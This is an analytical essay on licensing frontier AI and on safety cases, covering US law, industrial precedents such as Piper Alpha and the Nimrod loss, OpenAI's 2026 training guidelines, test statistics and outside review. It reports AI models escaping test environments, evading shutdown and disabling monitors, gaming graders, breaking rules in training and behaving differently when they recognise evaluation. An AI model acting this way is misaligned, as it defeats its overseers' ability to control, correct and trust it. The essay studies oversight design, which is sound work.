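In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law to create an AI licence, and developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication, though the court later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again.

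Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. A developer that wants to publish its weights has a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access to a model on its own servers. Congress could reduce the risk of courts striking down a licensing law by keeping reviews short and giving developers a quick route to court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required both and put the burden of proof on the censor. If judges applied that standard to AI, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, which would make licensing much more like a stopping rule.

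Models from abroad limit what any national licence can achieve. Hassabis would apply his standards to every frontier model on the American market, including foreign ones, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how to make Chinese developers submit theirs. Several of those developers publish their models' weights, which no authority can recall. A licence could still stop American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model and large businesses from using it, but it would do little about a criminal who downloads one.

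Senators quoted by Senator Gillibrand's office fear that opaque restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper, easier to obtain and more predictable. They want a clear public framework instead of case-by-case decisions. A licence with published criteria and a firm deadline would address much of that concern, but it would still impose a delay. If customers switched to a foreign model with weaker safeguards during the 30 days, the delay could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

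## Safety cases: who must prove what

A licensing agency that expects a developer to show its model is safe has to decide what would count as showing it. Several British industries use safety cases. The company must find and organise the evidence and write the argument that its system is safe, and a reviewer then looks for flaws. How much this protects the public depends on the quality of the argument and on what happens when the reviewer isn't persuaded.

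### A small example

A safety case starts from a top claim, which the company breaks into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The case also needs an explanation of why the evidence supports each claim, since a test result means little unless the reader knows why the test is relevant. The company lists its assumptions and the conditions under which the case lapses.

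The claim that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company is too vague to check. A developer could instead claim that, over the next 30 days, the run has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing anyone or doing more than $10 million of damage to outsiders. In this example, the model can use tools but has no live internet access. To cause serious harm, it must try something dangerous, get out of its test environment, and continue until it does the damage. The probabilities below are invented.

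| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | The case lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably won't try (1 in 10 that it does) | Tests of earlier versions; a review of the training tasks | It behaves in training as it did in tests | Monitors record a new kind of misbehaviour |
| If it tries, it probably won't get out (1 in 100 that it does) | Escape attempts by staff and by other models | Those attempts were as skilful as the model's would be | Someone changes the network, or the model becomes much better at hacking |
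| If it gets out, staff will probably stop it in time (1 in 10 that they don't). *Weakest link* | Practice shutdowns | The alarm and the stop both work | Either one fails, in practice or for real |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 10,000, which is half the limit.

The third claim is the weakest because a real automatic stop recently failed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an OpenAI research model reached the internet on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work, and engineers ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the stop in the example failed half the time, the overall risk would be 1 in 2,000, and the developer would have to halt the run or improve the safeguard.

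No one has reported serious harm from the September model, so a top claim like this one would have remained true through the incident even though two of its three supports had failed. A company that checked only the top claim would have recorded the month as safe.

Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A model that can get past the network controls may also be able to disable the monitor. If every model that got past the controls also disabled the monitor, the third safeguard would not reduce the risk, which would be 1 in 1,000.

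### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The offshore oil industry adopted it after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift didn't know this, and started the pump when another one failed. Managers on two neighbouring platforms kept producing oil while Piper Alpha burned, and some of it fed the fire.

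Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations in 1990. Under the regulations that followed in 1992, nobody may operate an offshore installation in British waters until the safety regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must show that it has identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident, and must revise the case when it changes the installation substantially. Cullen also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy had both overseen offshore safety and promoted oil production, so the government gave responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

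It is hard to tell how much safer this made the industry. No accident on a British platform since 1988 has killed nearly as many people. But Britain had one such disaster in its first 21 years or so of offshore production, and even at that rate it would have had about a one in six chance of avoiding another for the next 38 years. Oil and gas leaks are more informative because they are more common. Companies reported roughly half as many serious leaks a year in the late 2000s as in the late 1990s, though oil production fell by a similar share.

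The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that, per hour worked, offshore workers died more than four times as often in US waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is some evidence for European regulation, but not for safety cases in particular, because Norway does not require its regulator to accept a safety case. Fatality rates in ordinary years also mostly reflect falls and accidents with machinery, so they are weak evidence about the chance of another disaster like Piper Alpha.

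An accepted case also doesn't mean that a platform is in good condition. Between 2004 and 2007, the HSE inspected nearly 100 British installations, all of which needed accepted safety cases to operate, and found that many companies had not properly maintained safety-critical equipment.

### "Safe anyway"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and it should have identified that danger.

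The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss and reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the work as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the case as complete, and the independent adviser approved it without checking it properly. Like NASA's managers before *Challenger*, the people who prepared the case inferred safety from a clean record, even though the case was meant to test that inference.

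Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that such failures come from the task itself. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence as support. An engineer doing a hazard analysis instead imagines an accident and works out what could cause it. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. She pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's certification programme for submarines, which relies on detailed requirements and inspectors independent of the builders. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963.

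Defenders of safety cases reply that a company without one would have the same bias and give critics less to challenge. To make doubt part of the method, John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the reasons each claim might be false and trusting the claim only as far as engineers can rule those reasons out. In the training example, one reason would be that the automatic stop has never been tested against a model trying to avoid it.

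Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who adapted safety cases to AI in 2024, suggested that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator hears both sides. Haddon-Cave had used the same name for a shorter kind of safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected them. Their objection is more to the borrowed name than to the idea of a second team. The replies to Leveson are persuasive if somebody other than the author has the time, access and motive to find the flaws, because an author who also lists the doubts may leave out the most important one.

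### From the proposals of 2024 to OpenAI's

Clymer and colleagues described four ways to argue that an AI system is safe:

1. It isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. It is capable, but safeguards would prevent one.
3. Safeguards might fail, but the system would not try.
4. A trustworthy AI adviser has judged it to be safe.

Developers can use the first argument only until their models become dangerous enough to matter. Anthropic has admitted that its biology tests no longer support a strong argument that its models' risk is low, which shows that the first argument is starting to fail.

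The idea spread quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind put them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out most of the method. Researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, but that justification fails if they don't also use the techniques that worked there.

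Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. A developer typically writes one when deciding whether to release a finished model, and argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. They want a developer to start the case before training, use it to change how it trains the model, and keep it up to date until the model is retired. Otherwise the case may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document approving a decision the company has already made.

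This would have helped at OpenAI, where the trouble before the Hugging Face attack began with training tasks that agents could not complete without breaking rules. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers know how a thicker blade will behave, while nobody can predict as confidently how a change in training will alter a model's behavior. Starting earlier would give the developer more evidence and more chances to act on it, but much of that evidence would still come from tests.

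Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who later investigated the attack, has a different objection. He argues that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both object to working backwards from a conclusion.

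On 28 September 2026, eight days after its automatic stop failed, OpenAI moved some way towards the engineers' view. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said the documents would ideally amount to safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

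Under the guidelines, developers should review training tasks by hand as well as with AI, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and keep records that agents can't alter. An alarm should call a staff member and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. This proposal therefore stops before release, which was the focus of the 2024 proposals. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

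Zvi Mowshowitz thought full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. But he wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that even the complete list would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted developers to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That is sensible, because in the training example the company would otherwise have no direct evidence for its first claim.

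### How safe is acceptably safe?

OpenAI's guidelines set no maximum probability of harm, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in a safety case but disagree about whether to accept it. British regulators have published such limits for other hazards. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industrial site's risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

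Recent AI laws and bills also set the threshold for catastrophe at about fifty deaths. If the HSE's limit applied to the release in the opening example, and the one-in-a-thousand risk were spread over a year of use, the risk would be five times the limit. The chief executive would have to reduce the risk or delay the release.

British law requires the operator to stay below the limit and also to reduce the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose a delay would cost $20 billion and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is $10 billion, so the delay would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. To avoid the delay under British law, the company would have to show that a cost of twice the benefit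 is grossly disproportionate, which the regulator might well dispute.

Applying such a limit to AI raises several problems, including whether to set it for each model or for the whole industry. Twenty releases a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 risk of catastrophe, would together have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one over 25 years. A limit for each model would therefore allow a large total risk, but a limit for the whole industry would require someone to divide it among competitors.

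A regulator might also want the permitted probability of an accident to fall in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for an accident that killed a million people would then be 1 in 100 million a year, and no one could show that a model met it. Developers mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon. Capabilities are easier to test, but testing them doesn't show how likely anyone is to use them.

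Before comparing a risk with a limit, a company also has to decide which uses and dangers to include. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose models are immature, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. It finds no stable scientific consensus on many parts of the risk management process and deliberately proposes no solutions. A numerical limit can make a reviewer's decisions more consistent, but if the company leaves out a scenario that would kill people, its risk estimate will be too low whatever the limit is.

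### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a reviewer asks a developer to show that its model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. One failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

NASA could never have flown the shuttle that many times, but an AI developer can easily run that many tests. If each trial took an agent four hours, 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel would finish in five days. But the calculation works only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and test the same system the company will go on to use, and if someone notices every failure.

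AI tests are seldom independent, because developers reuse the same tasks. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 tasks that the model attempts 100 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent trials. That many trials would support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200.

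Tests also differ from real use, where malicious people search for the rare request that gets past a safeguard. The system changes during training, too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put what the grader would reward ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. A clean test result from the first week of training may therefore not apply in the fourth.

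A model that can tell it is being tested creates a worse problem. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 3,000 of the 30,000 trials provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so they support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can provide that evidence. OpenAI's guidelines recommend measuring how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress above a set level. This would help, but a developer can measure only the recognition it can detect.

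Failures are also easy to miss when agents produce more material than people can read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the results often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

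Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A training run of a million tasks would contain about 100 failures, any of which might lead to harm if the other safeguards failed. So testing the model's behaviour alone cannot support the top claim. Some of the other claims are easier to test. About 30 practice shutdowns without a failure would support the 1 in 10 figure for stopping a model in time, provided that the practice resembled a real escape, including a model that tries to stay running. A developer could therefore strengthen the weakest part of the example with fairly little effort.

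### Who can reject the case?

The HSE can refuse an offshore operator's safety case, and the operator then can't run the platform. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff would record their dissents, and the approvers would see a list of the remaining risks. Three signatures are better than one, but all three signers are senior executives of the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

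It is less clear who makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has since been rewriting those rules. Its November post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, and does not make clear whether any review is compulsory.

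The four outside organisations that began assessing OpenAI in November come closer to independent reviewers. OpenAI said their work would complement its safety cases, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine four claims that could go straight into one:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
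3. Models have not attempted it in use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people will work on this for four months. Apollo's terms give them some protection. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know where the gaps were.

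Critics say the access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. She told NPR that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answers that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

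Better access would make the assessors more likely to find a flaw like those in the Nimrod case, but they still couldn't refuse the case, because their task is to assess and report. Federal guidance doesn't change this, since the evidence still has to satisfy the developer's own leaders. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. These advise developers to use independent auditors, and to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also advise developers to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, which addresses the weakest link in the example.

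Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. It could write common requirements for safety cases and employ reviewers who don't work for the developer whose case they judge. To do what the HSE does offshore, it would need a power that members could not revoke to stop any of them from training or releasing a model.

Florida's attorney general has tried to get an outside veto through the courts. In late September he asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved OpenAI's safeguards. He argued in the motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. If a judge granted the order, someone would still have to choose the third party and decide what level of risk it could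 approve.
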